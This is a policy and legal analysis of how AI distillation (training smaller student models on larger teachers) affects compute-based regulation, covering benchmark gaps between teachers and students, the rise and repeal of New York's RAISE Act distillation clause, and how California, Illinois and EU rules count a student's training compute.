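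These experiments measured how well small models predicted text, not how well they reasoned. The results do not show whether training a teacher with reinforcement learning just for a single student would be worthwhile.

### What students fail to learn

Busbridge and colleagues found that as the teacher improves, the student has more trouble matching the teacher's probabilities and eventually performs worse. This effect, called the capacity gap, depends on how well each model can learn as well as on its size. A teacher trained with 10^26 operations might therefore be no more useful to a very small student than a weaker teacher.

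The gains can also be narrow. Alibaba tested R1 and a 70-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on R1's text:

| Test | R1 (teacher) | 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (math) | 97.3 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 79.8 | 70.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 92.9 | 89.3 |
| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 91.8 | 71.8 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 92.3 | 60.6 |
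| AIME 2024 in 55 languages | 73.5 | 29.3 |

The student came close to its teacher, R1, in math but fell far behind on open-ended requests. Its math score also fell by more than half when the problems were in many languages. Someone who looked only at the math results would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability the student had.

Not all distilled models are this narrow. Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba distilled from its own larger models, scored 85.8 on Arena-Hard and 65.4 on the multilingual math test with about a ninth as many parameters. Part of the difference probably comes from pretraining, since Qwen3's data covered 119 languages and dialects.

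DeepSeek's other students also show how much the result depends on the starting model. DeepSeek trained all six on the same 800,000 samples, but the 32-billion-parameter student based on Qwen2.5 scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024 and 82.2 on C-Eval, while the Llama student, with more than twice as many parameters, scored 70.0 and 71.8. Size also mattered, since the smallest Qwen student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9 percent on AIME. Training on a few billion tokens from a teacher can bring out and organize what a model learned in pretraining, but it cannot replace pretraining on trillions of tokens.

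Long tasks are another weak point. *On Policy Distillation* discusses a 2026 paper that found the usual token-by-token version of the method "surprisingly brittle" over long tasks and proposed a fix. This matters because companies increasingly sell models as agents that work for hours, and most of the experiments above used questions with short final answers.

The criticism that a distilled model may copy its teacher's style and confidence but not its accuracy is now mostly outdated. In 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and the results often sounded like ChatGPT without being as accurate. *RL[1/n]* (2026), a set of notes on Thinking Machines Lab's post, still lists this as a risk of training on a teacher's text. R1's students show that the problem does not always occur, since they solve competition problems with definite answers, which a model cannot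 do just by sounding confident. But the large gap on Arena-Hard is a reason to keep testing students on more than math.

DeepSeek also warns that distillation may not be enough to advance the frontier, which may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Student models sometimes outperform their teachers, as a few did in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, but these findings don't show that a developer can use distillation to get far ahead of the best existing model.

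### Is the saving tenfold?

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related methods let developers reach a teacher's capabilities with up to about ten times less compute, and they use this figure to propose lower thresholds for such models. The estimate rests on a mixed group of earlier studies:

| Model or method | What the figure compares | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Orca | A 13-billion-parameter student with ChatGPT | 10 times less compute |
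| TinyBERT | The student's size with its teacher's | 7.5 times smaller |
| DistilBERT | The student's size with its teacher's | 40 percent smaller |
| MiniMA | A student with its teacher, Llama 2 7B | 50 times less compute |
| MiniLLM | Distilled and ordinary models with the same performance | 60 percent less compute |
| Kickstarting | Reinforcement-learning agents with and without teachers | 9.58 times fewer steps |
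| Reincarnation | Agents that reuse earlier training and agents that start over | 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier agent, 2 to 5 times less to beat it |

Measuring a saving requires comparing two equally good models. Among the language models in the list, Pistillo and Villalobos present such a comparison only for MiniLLM, and its 60 percent reduction in compute is a 2.5-fold saving, not a tenfold one. Kickstarting and reincarnation come closer to tenfold, but those studies trained reinforcement-learning agents rather than language models. Orca is one of the 2023 imitation models. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that researchers did not design these experiments to measure compute savings.

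They also assume that a student ten times smaller than its teacher needs about ten times less compute. Qwen3 shows why this can be wrong. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters, 29 times as many as Qwen3-8B, but uses only 22 billion of them on each token. If both models trained on all 36 trillion tokens, the large one took about 4.8 × 10^24 operations and the small one 1.7 × 10^24, a difference of less than three times. The small model also scored lower on AIME 2024, at 76.0 percent against 85.7.

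Newer studies therefore support a saving of ten times or more only in the later part of training, where distillation from a teacher replaces reinforcement learning. Over a model's whole training, ten times is probably too high an estimate for a developer that pretrains its own student, but it can be far too low for one that starts from a model someone else released. DeepSeek used at most 1.5 × 10^22 operations on its 32-billion-parameter student, less than 1/200 of the operations used in the pretraining behind R1, because Alibaba had already pretrained the student.

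### A teacher above the threshold and a student below it

Suppose a company trains a teacher model that uses 300 billion parameters per token on 60 trillion tokens. It also pretrains a 32-billion-parameter student on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did for Qwen3. The teacher then generates 800,000 answers averaging 10,000 tokens each, or 8 billion tokens in total, and the student trains on them three times.

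| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 300 billion × 60 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 |
| Pretraining the student | 6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Writing the answers | 2 × 300 billion × 8 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 |
| Training the student on the answers | 6 × 32 billion × 24 billion | 4.6 × 10^21 |

The teacher's training compute is just above the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Training the student took about 6.9 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of that threshold and below the EU's 10^25. The whole project took about 1.15 × 10^26 operations, 17 times as many as the student's training. If the company had downloaded the student's base model instead of pretraining one, its own work on the student would have taken only 4.6 × 10^21 operations, less than 1/20,000 of the American threshold.

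The student's compute figure leaves out the teacher's own training. If the student learns from text the teacher wrote, the figure omits little else, because generating the answers took about as much computation as training on them. It would omit much more if the student matched the teacher's probabilities throughout pretraining, because the teacher would have to process all 36 trillion tokens. That would take 2.2 × 10^25 operations, which is three times the student's own training compute and more than twice the EU's threshold.

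The teacher compute missing from a student's total can also be small. Casper and colleagues found that DeepSeek's figure for V3 left out the cost of R1, which DeepSeek has since published. Turning V3's base model into R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, about 5 percent of the hours DeepSeek reported for V3. R1, the teacher, took little additional compute because it started from the same pretrained model as the student, V3. In the example above, the teacher had its own pretraining and took 16 times as much compute as the student. A regulator who saw only the student's total could not tell these two cases apart.

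## How did New York's spending test for distilled models work, and why was it repealed?

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that counted some distilled models as frontier models even if their own training took far fewer than 10^26 operations. The teacher model's training had to exceed that threshold, and the student's had to cost more than $5 million. The bill imposed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the legislature agreed to replace most of it with wording from California's SB 53, which has no distillation clause. None of the reasons on record for the change concerns distillation.

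### How the clause changed

Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Bores said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview from before the bill passed, that the distillation clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek." He wanted the law to cover companies, especially overseas ones, that reached capabilities similar to the leading companies' by learning from their models. A supporter's post, *NY State has a new frontier model bill*, called the clause the biggest difference from earlier bills in the style of California's SB 1047.

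Bores introduced the bill in the Assembly in early March 2025, and the Senate version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), followed on March 27. The bill defined two kinds of frontier model: a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and any model distilled from one of those, whatever it cost. The $5 million floor was in the definition of a "large developer," a company that had trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The New York State Senate then printed an amended version that kept this structure.

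The final version dates from June 9, according to Plural Policy's *A 6453*, and the legislature passed it three days later. This version, which the New York State Senate printed as S6953-B, applied the $5 million floor to the cost of the student, so a student that cost less was no longer a frontier model. Bores had already described the floor this way in the interview, and the June version made the bill match his explanation.

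| Version | Which students were frontier models | What the $5 million floor applied to | Which computation counted toward cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, and the first amendment | Every student of a model above both thresholds | The developer's most expensive frontier model | Computation used in training the model |
| Passed in June 2025 | Only students that cost more than $5 million | Each student | Computation used in the final training run |
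| Signed in March 2026 | None on account of their teacher | No floor | No cost test |

Moving the floor narrowed the bill. Under the March version, a large developer would have needed a safety protocol before releasing any student of a frontier model, even one that cost a few hundred dollars to train. The cost of training such students also counted toward the $100 million total. Suppose a firm spent $5.1 million training one student and $4.9 million training each of twenty more, for a total of $103.1 million. The March version would have made the firm a large developer, but under the June version only the first student would have been a frontier model, so the firm's total would have been $5.1 million.

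The March version counted only money spent on frontier models, so it was narrower than some readers feared. A commenter on the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis of the bill thought it would cover a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialized models and then had an intern distill a very large open model for a couple of hundred dollars. But the $100 million would not have counted if the specialized models were below 10^26 operations, because they would not have been frontier models.

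### What the definitions meant

The bill as passed defined "compute cost" as the price of the "compute used in the final training run of a model." Developers had to use average published prices for cloud computing in the United States at the start of training, even if they owned their chips or trained the model abroad. They made their own estimates, which only had to be reasonable. The March version would have required large developers to report their total compute cost to the attorney general every year. The legislature dropped this requirement, which left officials with no routine way to see the figures.

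At the median on-demand price in the fall of 2026, $3.92 per H100-hour, $5 million buys about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly 1/67 of the American threshold. DeepSeek's reported cost for V3, $5.576 million, is just above the $5 million floor, which may have been set with that figure in mind.

The Act did not define the "final training run," and whether a student met the spending floor could depend on that definition. At $3.92 an hour, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter student in the example at the end of the previous section would cost about $23 million, and training it on the teacher's answers would cost about $15,000. The student is far above the floor if the final run includes pretraining, but far below it if the run includes only the last stage. A firm that downloads a base model and trains it on a teacher's answers has an even stronger case for counting only the last stage, since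 someone else did the pretraining.

The Act defined "knowledge distillation" as any "supervised learning technique" that used a larger model, or a larger model's output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities." Supervised learning trains a model on examples that come with the right answer. Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate that Google researchers developed "knowledge distillation" in 2015 for image and speech recognition, while AI companies now often use distillation to create synthetic data. The Act used the older name, but its definition could also cover synthetic data because it included a larger model's output. The definition set no minimum share of training data that had to come from the larger model, so a smaller model could qualify even if only part of its data did.

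Other parts of the definition were hard to apply. The Act did not specify how to measure which model was larger. Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model uses only 22 billion parameters on each token, so a student that uses all of its 32 billion is smaller in total parameters but larger in parameters used per token. The Act also did not include a test for similar capabilities. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student nearly matched its teacher, R1, in math but fell far behind on open-ended requests, so lawyers could have argued either side. The clause therefore allowed the disputes over test results that a compute threshold is supposed to avoid.

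The teacher had to be a frontier model itself, trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. In June 2025, Mowshowitz thought, based on Epoch AI's estimates, that xAI's Grok 3 was probably the only model above 10^26. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so a company that bought a closed model's answers to train its own model might not have known whether the teacher qualified.

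Finally, the Act imposed its duties only on large developers, meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in compute costs on training frontier models. Bores confirmed that this total was cumulative "over all time." The Act exempted universities doing academic research. If a developer transferred all its rights in a frontier model, the recipient became the large developer.

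### Working through the cases

The cases below use the June 2025 text and assume the original teacher exceeds both thresholds. All training costs are compute costs as the Act defined them.

| Case | Is the student a frontier model? | Does the developer have duties? |
|---|---|---|
| A startup trains one student for $6 million. | Yes | No, because its total is $6 million. |
| A firm trains twenty students for $5.1 million each. | Yes, all twenty | Yes, because its total is $102 million. |
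| A firm trains a hundred students for $4.9 million each. | No | No, because none of the $490 million counts. |
| A firm trains one student for $101 million, using fewer than 10^26 operations. | Yes | Yes |
| A large laboratory distills its own teacher into an $8 million student. | Yes | Yes |
| The same laboratory makes a $3 million student. | No | Not for this student |
| A firm trains a $20 million model on the answers of another student. | No | No |
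| A firm trains a $20 million student that is as large as its teacher. | No | No |
| A firm pays $40 million for a teacher's answers and $3 million to train on them. | No | No |
| A firm uses on-policy distillation. | Unclear | Only if its qualifying models cost more than $100 million in total |

Bores used the example of twenty student models at $5 million each. But both tests required more than the stated sum, so twenty models at exactly $5 million each would have met neither test.

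The clause would probably have mattered most for students that large laboratories distilled from their own models. Training a qualifying teacher was enough to make a laboratory a large developer. Under the clause, the laboratory also needed a safety protocol, recorded test results and appropriate safeguards for each student that cost more than $5 million before release. Without the clause, these duties would have applied to the teacher but not to a smaller product with nearly the same abilities.

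The clause covered only distillation from a model above both main thresholds, so a student's own students were exempt. A developer could avoid the clause by distilling a large model into an intermediate one for less than $5 million, then using the intermediate model as the teacher for an expensive student. Neither student would be a frontier model. The second student might lose some ability because of the extra step, and it would still count as a frontier model if it was also distilled directly from the original teacher.

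The size condition excluded another common practice, using one model to improve another of the same size. DeepSeek did this when it used R1 to improve V3, which has the same number of parameters. Such training was not "knowledge distillation" under the Act, however much it cost. Transferring abilities from a small model to a larger one, as SIA-Lab later did, wouldn't have counted either.

On-policy distillation is harder to classify. The teacher's feedback on every token resembles supervised learning, but a developer can also run it as reinforcement learning, with the teacher's score as the reward. The classification might not have mattered much in practice. Alibaba's 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation would cost about $7,000 at $3.92 an hour. Pretraining the same 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $5.8 million, so only a final run that included pretraining could have crossed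 the spending floor.

Money spent on a teacher model's answers did not count because the teacher produces them before the student's final training run starts. The March version, which covered all computation used in training a model, would have made it easier for a regulator to argue that generating the answers was part of the cost.

The result is less clear when a student matches its teacher's probabilities throughout pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter student above, running the teacher on all 36 trillion tokens would cost about $72 million. If both models run at the same time, the teacher's computation is arguably part of the final run, and the student costs about $95 million. If the developer computes and stores the probabilities beforehand, the student arguably costs $23 million. The finished model could be identical either way, but running both models at the same time would bring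 the developer much closer to the $100 million total.

### Did spending $5 million bring a startup under the Act?

Several critics and law firms described the Act as if spending $5 million on distillation were enough to bring a developer under it. The lawyer John Eden gave the most detailed example in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), where he called the clause a "trap." He concluded that a startup with $30 million in capital that had spent $5 million on distillation would have to write and maintain safety protocols.

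This is wrong, because only large developers had to have protocols. A developer had to have spent more than $100 million on compute to count as large, and a startup with $30 million could hardly have done that. The student model in the example would not have been a frontier model either, since it did not cost more than $5 million. Eden's summary also combined two versions of the law. He took the distillation clause from the signed text and the definition of a large developer, with its $500 million revenue threshold, from the agreed replacement. The startup in his example was far below that threshold too.

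Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) presented spending $5 million on distillation as an alternative to spending $100 million on ordinary training, and gave availability in New York as the only other condition. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed the $5 million among the criteria for being a large developer. This may just be loose wording, because DWT also listed the $100 million total and used only that figure when comparing the law with California's.

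The AI Alliance, a group of more than 190 organizations that promotes open AI development, made the same mistake while campaigning against the bill. Its *Don't let the RAISE Act drive New York's innovators, researchers, and businesses* warned that the bill would regulate anyone who spent more than $5 million on a frontier model or a model distilled from one. Yet on the same page, the group complained that the bill exempted some smaller developers regardless of risk. In a June 10, 2025 letter, it also argued that startups would face obligations for building AI derived from frontier models.

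The mistake was easy to make because the bill used dollar amounts in two separate definitions, one for which models were frontier models and another for which developers had duties. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Bores, had prepared questions on the definitions but misunderstood how they fit together until Bores explained them. DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) described the two steps correctly. When a lobbyist for the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the bill an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups, Mowshowitz replied that "exactly zero" of them would have to do anything.

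The AI Alliance had a better argument about open models. A large developer's protocol had to describe tests for whether others could use its frontier model "to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. This included distillation by strangers, since an expensive student model was itself a frontier model. The group argued that no open-source developer could predict what every such student would do. The Act required only reasonable protections, and it attributed harm by another person to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable. But a company that publishes its model's parameters has little control over who distills it, so the duty would have been harder for open developers to meet than for closed ones.

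### Would the clause have covered DeepSeek?

The clause would probably have missed the kind of company Bores had in mind, though the critics worried that it would cover too many. He acknowledged that the Act would not apply to DeepSeek-V3 because, by his account, V3 had learned from OpenAI's o1, which was below 10^26 operations and so did not qualify as a teacher. He expected the clause to cover "a DeepSeek like thing in the future."

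Even if the teacher model qualified, the law would have applied to a future developer like DeepSeek only if it spent more than $100 million. That would take eighteen training runs the size of V3's at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, or ten at the American list price of $3.92. A company that trained one excellent student model for $6 million or $11 million would have had no duties. The threshold protected startups, but it also exempted any foreign developer that used distillation to keep its costs below $100 million.

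Mowshowitz asked OpenAI's o3-pro how many students would cross the $5 million floor. Its answer was probably none in mid-2025, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception. Its estimate for 2029 was about six companies, in addition to the six or so that trained frontier models from scratch. Many of the additional six would still have been below the $100 million total. These estimates are a chatbot's guesses, but they support the view that the clause would have applied mainly to students made by the largest laboratories.

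### Why the clause disappeared

New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature then passes the agreed changes, called chapter amendments, as a separate bill. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* records that the Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 votes to 1, and that Governor Hochul received it on December 9, 2025, and signed it ten days later.

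Industry groups had lobbied against the bill in the intervening months. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one of them, the American Innovators Network, had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 to lobby in the state that year. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and some of its advertisements presented the bill as bad for startups.

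Hochul opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors got her to accept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new state office with broader powers than California's. They lost the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and the test based on computing costs, which the final text replaced with one based on revenue. City & State did not list the distillation clause among the major losses.

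Hochul explained her objections in a memorandum that accompanied her signature. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her as objecting to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." She then listed the agreed changes, which DWT also quoted: published safety frameworks with standard criteria, the 72-hour deadline, a new office, and permission for developers to describe the limits of their knowledge when an incident involves a model modified by someone else. None of this concerns distillation. Phrases such as "similar or equivalent capabilities" could be called vague, but there is no evidence that Hochul had them in mind.

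The legislature did not give a reason either. Its replacement bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), begins with ten findings on matters such as transparency, incident reporting and catastrophic risk, none of which mentions distillation.

The stated goal was consistency with California. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amendments addressed Hochul's concerns by aligning New York's law with SB 53. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy." In the podcast interview, Bores recalled an earlier bill for which he had copied a California law on employees' inventions word for word, which won the technology industry's support because companies would have no extra work to do.

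The most likely explanation is therefore that New York dropped the distillation clause because the California text had nothing like it. As MultiState notes, the new definition of a frontier model leaves out distilled models as a category, so a model no longer qualifies just because it was distilled from a frontier model.

The original Act was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the replacement had passed the second chamber on March 11, but Hochul did not sign it until March 27, when the effective date moved to January 1, 2027. On a literal reading, New York's distillation clause was therefore in force for eight days, even though the legislature had already voted to repeal it.

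### Did other states have a similar clause?

DLA Piper notes that California's SB 53 does not include the concept of knowledge distillation. In *Frontier Model Safety*, a talk comparing state bills, Bores described a Massachusetts bill by Senator Barry Finegold as almost an exact copy of SB 1047. He also mentioned a Texas bill from which legislators removed most of the provisions on frontier models.

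The closest equivalent to New York's $5 million floor is SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold, with its $10 million condition. But that threshold applied only to further training of a covered model. A student is usually a separate model with its own parameters, so a developer could have trained one on a covered model's answers without fine-tuning the covered model.

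## How do laws now on the books count a distilled model's compute?

None of the three American state laws mentions distillation. On the most natural reading, a teacher's training compute counts toward a student's total only if the developer builds the student from the teacher's parameters. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act lead to nearly the same result but also count the compute used to generate private training text with the teacher. Because the EU's threshold is a tenth of the states' threshold, that extra compute can push a student over it.

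### The counting rule in the state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its definitions, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, set the threshold at more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations," so a developer can't avoid it by training with integer arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." A student model that can do only one narrow task is not a foundation model, so the law does not cover it, however much compute its training used.

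New York's amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, uses the same words and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the Illinois law's definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states. The engrossed bill from the Illinois General Assembly has the same counting rule as California's law.

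The total "shall include" the listed kinds of training, but this wording does not rule out counting other computation, such as that used to generate data. It is also unclear whose computation counts when one firm builds on another firm's model.

The definition of a frontier developer partly settles the second point. In California and New York, a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power of its own to meet the threshold, so a firm that adds a little training to someone else's very large model does not become a frontier developer that way, even if the result is a frontier model. The engrossed Illinois bill instead covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications." The difference may be only in drafting, but it gives a regulator more room to argue that inherited computation counts.

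No known court ruling or state guidance addresses how to count a distilled model's compute. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in effect, so only California's could have led to any. New York's new AI office could clarify the matter in its yearly reports starting in 2028, which must recommend any needed changes to the state's law.

### Three students under the state laws

Consider again the teacher from the earlier example, which uses 300 billion parameters per token and took 1.08 × 10^26 operations to train. Suppose its developer makes three students:

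- **From-scratch student:** The company pretrains a new 32-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens and then trains it on the teacher's answers. This takes about 6.9 × 10^24 operations, plus 4.8 × 10^21 for the teacher to write the answers.
- **Pruned student:** The company removes two-thirds of the teacher's parameters, which is called pruning. It retrains the remaining 100 billion on 1 trillion tokens to match the original teacher's probabilities. Training the student and running the teacher each take 6 × 10^23 operations, for a total of 1.2 × 10^24.
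- **Borrowed-base student:** The company downloads another firm's 32-billion-parameter model, which took 6.9 × 10^24 operations to pretrain, and trains it on the teacher's answers. The company's own training takes only 4.6 × 10^21 operations.

The teacher's training compute probably does not count toward the from-scratch student's total. The student has its own original training run and contains none of the teacher's parameters, so the company has not modified a preceding model. A regulator could still point to the word "include" and argue that the company used the teacher's computation to train the student. That argument would be especially difficult in New York, where the legislature repealed a clause written for distilled models.

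There is a stronger case for counting the compute the teacher uses to write the answers, because it directly produces the student's training data. Including it makes no practical difference here, since the student's total is about a fourteenth of the threshold either way.

The teacher's training compute probably counts toward the pruned student's total. Removing parameters and retraining the rest is a material modification of a preceding foundation model, and the teacher's pretraining was that model's original training run. The total would then be about 1.09 × 10^26 operations, which would make the student a frontier model. The company could argue that a network with a third of the parameters is a new model whose original training run was the retraining. In that case, the total would be at most 1.2 × 10^24, about an eightieth of the threshold. The law has no test for when a modified model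 becomes a new one, but the company would have trouble explaining why the computation that produced the student's parameters should not count.

The teacher's training probably does not count toward the borrowed-base student's compute, for the same reason as with the from-scratch student. Whether the other firm's pretraining counts is less clear, but including it would bring the total to only 6.9 × 10^24 operations.

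The answer would matter if the open base model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, because the student would then arguably be a frontier model. The company in this example became a frontier developer when it trained its teacher, so it would have to publish a transparency report before releasing the student. A startup that made the same student with answers bought from someone else's teacher would not be a frontier developer in California or New York, so it would not have to publish a report.

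The counting rule also affects what the public learns about a company that sells only student models. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model, meaning when it makes the model available to others. A company could keep a teacher above 10^26 operations for its own use and sell a student trained from scratch with many of the same abilities, without having to publish a transparency report for either. If the company also had enough revenue to be a large frontier developer, its safety framework and confidential reports on internal use would still have to cover the teacher.

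### The EU's two compute counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use two thresholds. A model is normally a "general-purpose AI model" if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The higher threshold, which comes from the AI Act, is 10^25 operations, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

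The lower threshold of 10^23 operations is only an indication. A model that took 10^24 operations to train is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if it took fewer than 10^23. The threshold is low enough to cover many small student models. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations because it trained on 36 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025) had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its smaller reference models, which academics and nonprofits had trained only for research, were not typical of models the law should cover.

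The two thresholds use different measures of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, only the operations that directly contribute to updating its parameters count. The provider must use a broader, "cumulative" count of the computation that contributed to a model's capabilities to determine whether it crosses 10^25 operations.

| Activity | Does it count toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other updates to the model's parameters | Yes |
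| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Earlier training of parameters that the developer reuses or merges | Yes |
| Training a teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations, red-teaming and failed experiments in data generation | No |

The counts can differ greatly for a small student. Suppose a 300-billion-parameter teacher writes 10 trillion tokens, and a 1-billion-parameter student trains on them once. The student's training takes 6 × 10^22 operations, which is below the threshold for a general-purpose model. The teacher uses a hundred times as many, 6 × 10^24, to write the text. If the text stays private, the cumulative count includes both and is more than halfway to the threshold for systemic risk.

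Discarded text can add much more to the count. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the best 10, the Commission expects it to count the computation for all 100. The exclusion for public data has a weaker justification. The Commission reasons that public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data, but a company that generated the text knows where it came from. As the guidelines are written, that company could leave the computation out of its count by publishing the text, although its competitors could then train on it too.

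### The same students in the EU

The guidelines explicitly exclude the teacher's training compute from the count for a student trained from scratch. The private answers add only 4.8 × 10^21 operations, so the total stays at 6.9 × 10^24. The student is a general-purpose model, but the law does not presume that it poses systemic risk.

The pruned student contains the teacher's parameters, so the computation that trained them counts. The company could argue otherwise, because the guidelines exclude the training of a teacher used in distillation, and here the same model is both the teacher and the source of the parameters. But the rule on reused parameters fits better, since a pruned model depends on the original training much more directly than one that only learned from the teacher's text. The student's total is about 1.09 × 10^26 operations, more than ten times the EU's threshold.

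The Commission's definition of a model's "lifecycle" supports the same result. A lifecycle begins with a large pretraining run, and anything the same provider develops from that run is part of the same model. The pruned student is therefore arguably a later stage of the teacher, while the from-scratch student starts a new lifecycle because it has its own large pretraining run.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines more broadly. It states that smaller distilled variants remain general-purpose models if the larger originals met the test, because the original model's compute counts too. This interpretation is plausible for a student derived from the original pretraining run, but it conflicts with the annex if it means that every student must count its teacher's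 compute.

The company has no provider duties for the borrowed-base student because it used too little compute to modify the base model. Under the Commission's "one-third rule," a firm that modifies another firm's model normally becomes the provider of the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third of the base model's compute is 2.3 × 10^24 operations, and the company used 4.6 × 10^21, about a five-hundredth of that threshold.

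| Student | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| From-scratch | It is probably not a frontier model, at about 6.9 × 10^24 operations. | It is a general-purpose model, but the law does not presume systemic risk. |
| Pruned | It is probably a frontier model, at about 1.09 × 10^26 operations. | The law presumes systemic risk. |
| Borrowed-base | It is not a frontier model, whether or not the base model's pretraining counts. | The company is not the provider of the modified model. |

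The American and European rules treat these particular student models in much the same way. The teacher's training compute counts toward a student's total if the student was built by copying the teacher's parameters, but not if it was only trained on the teacher's answers. The Commission states this rule explicitly, while the state laws leave it to interpretation.

A company could still argue that its pruned student should be exempt from the stricter European duties. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the company could submit test results showing that pruning had left the student far behind them. It would bear the burden of proof and have to comply with the duties while the Commission considered the case. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption.

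The EU's rules may also cover a teacher that the company never sells. Under the guidelines, a model that a provider uses only internally can count as on the market if the provider could not offer its products or services to others without it. A teacher that generates training data for a commercial student could qualify, although the Commission doesn't give that example. A recital in the Act, which the consultation document quotes, suggests that models with systemic risk should always carry the relevant duties. If the Commission took this view, a company that sold only the from-scratch student would still owe the systemic-risk duties for its teacher.

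### When the choice of method changes the EU result

The from-scratch student used very little text from its teacher. Many developers could use far more, which would quickly raise the EU's count. The total would reach 10^25 operations if the teacher wrote about 5.1 trillion (a seventh) of the student's 36 trillion pretraining tokens and the company kept them private. The share would be lower if the company discarded some of the text the teacher wrote.

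If the student matched the teacher's probabilities throughout pretraining, running the teacher would add 2.2 × 10^25 operations and bring the total to about 2.9 × 10^25, well past the threshold. The guidelines don't discuss this method specifically, but they tell providers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, and they exclude only the teacher's training. The most natural reading is that the operations for running the teacher count.

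Under the American state laws, this student would be at less than a third of the threshold even if a regulator counted the teacher's compute. The same model could therefore be subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties without being a frontier model in California.

Developers often have to estimate these figures, especially when they buy answers from another company. The consultation draft allowed reasonable estimates for synthetic data from someone else's model, because the buyer may not know how much text the seller discarded. The final guidelines let providers estimate the whole count by any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent and document their assumptions. A provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations for a student model that actually took 1.04 × 10^25.

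Providers are supposed to estimate a model's compute before a large pretraining run starts and keep monitoring the total afterward. If they learn that a model has crossed or will cross 10^25, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. A student model that is under the threshold after pretraining can cross it later if the provider keeps adding reinforcement learning and training on text from a teacher.

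### How the one-third rule works for distilled models

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that firms that modify a model become providers only "in exceptional circumstances." Distillation onto an open base illustrates why, because it can add little compute. Even the largest estimate for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, 1.5 × 10^22 operations, is tiny compared with a typical pretraining run.

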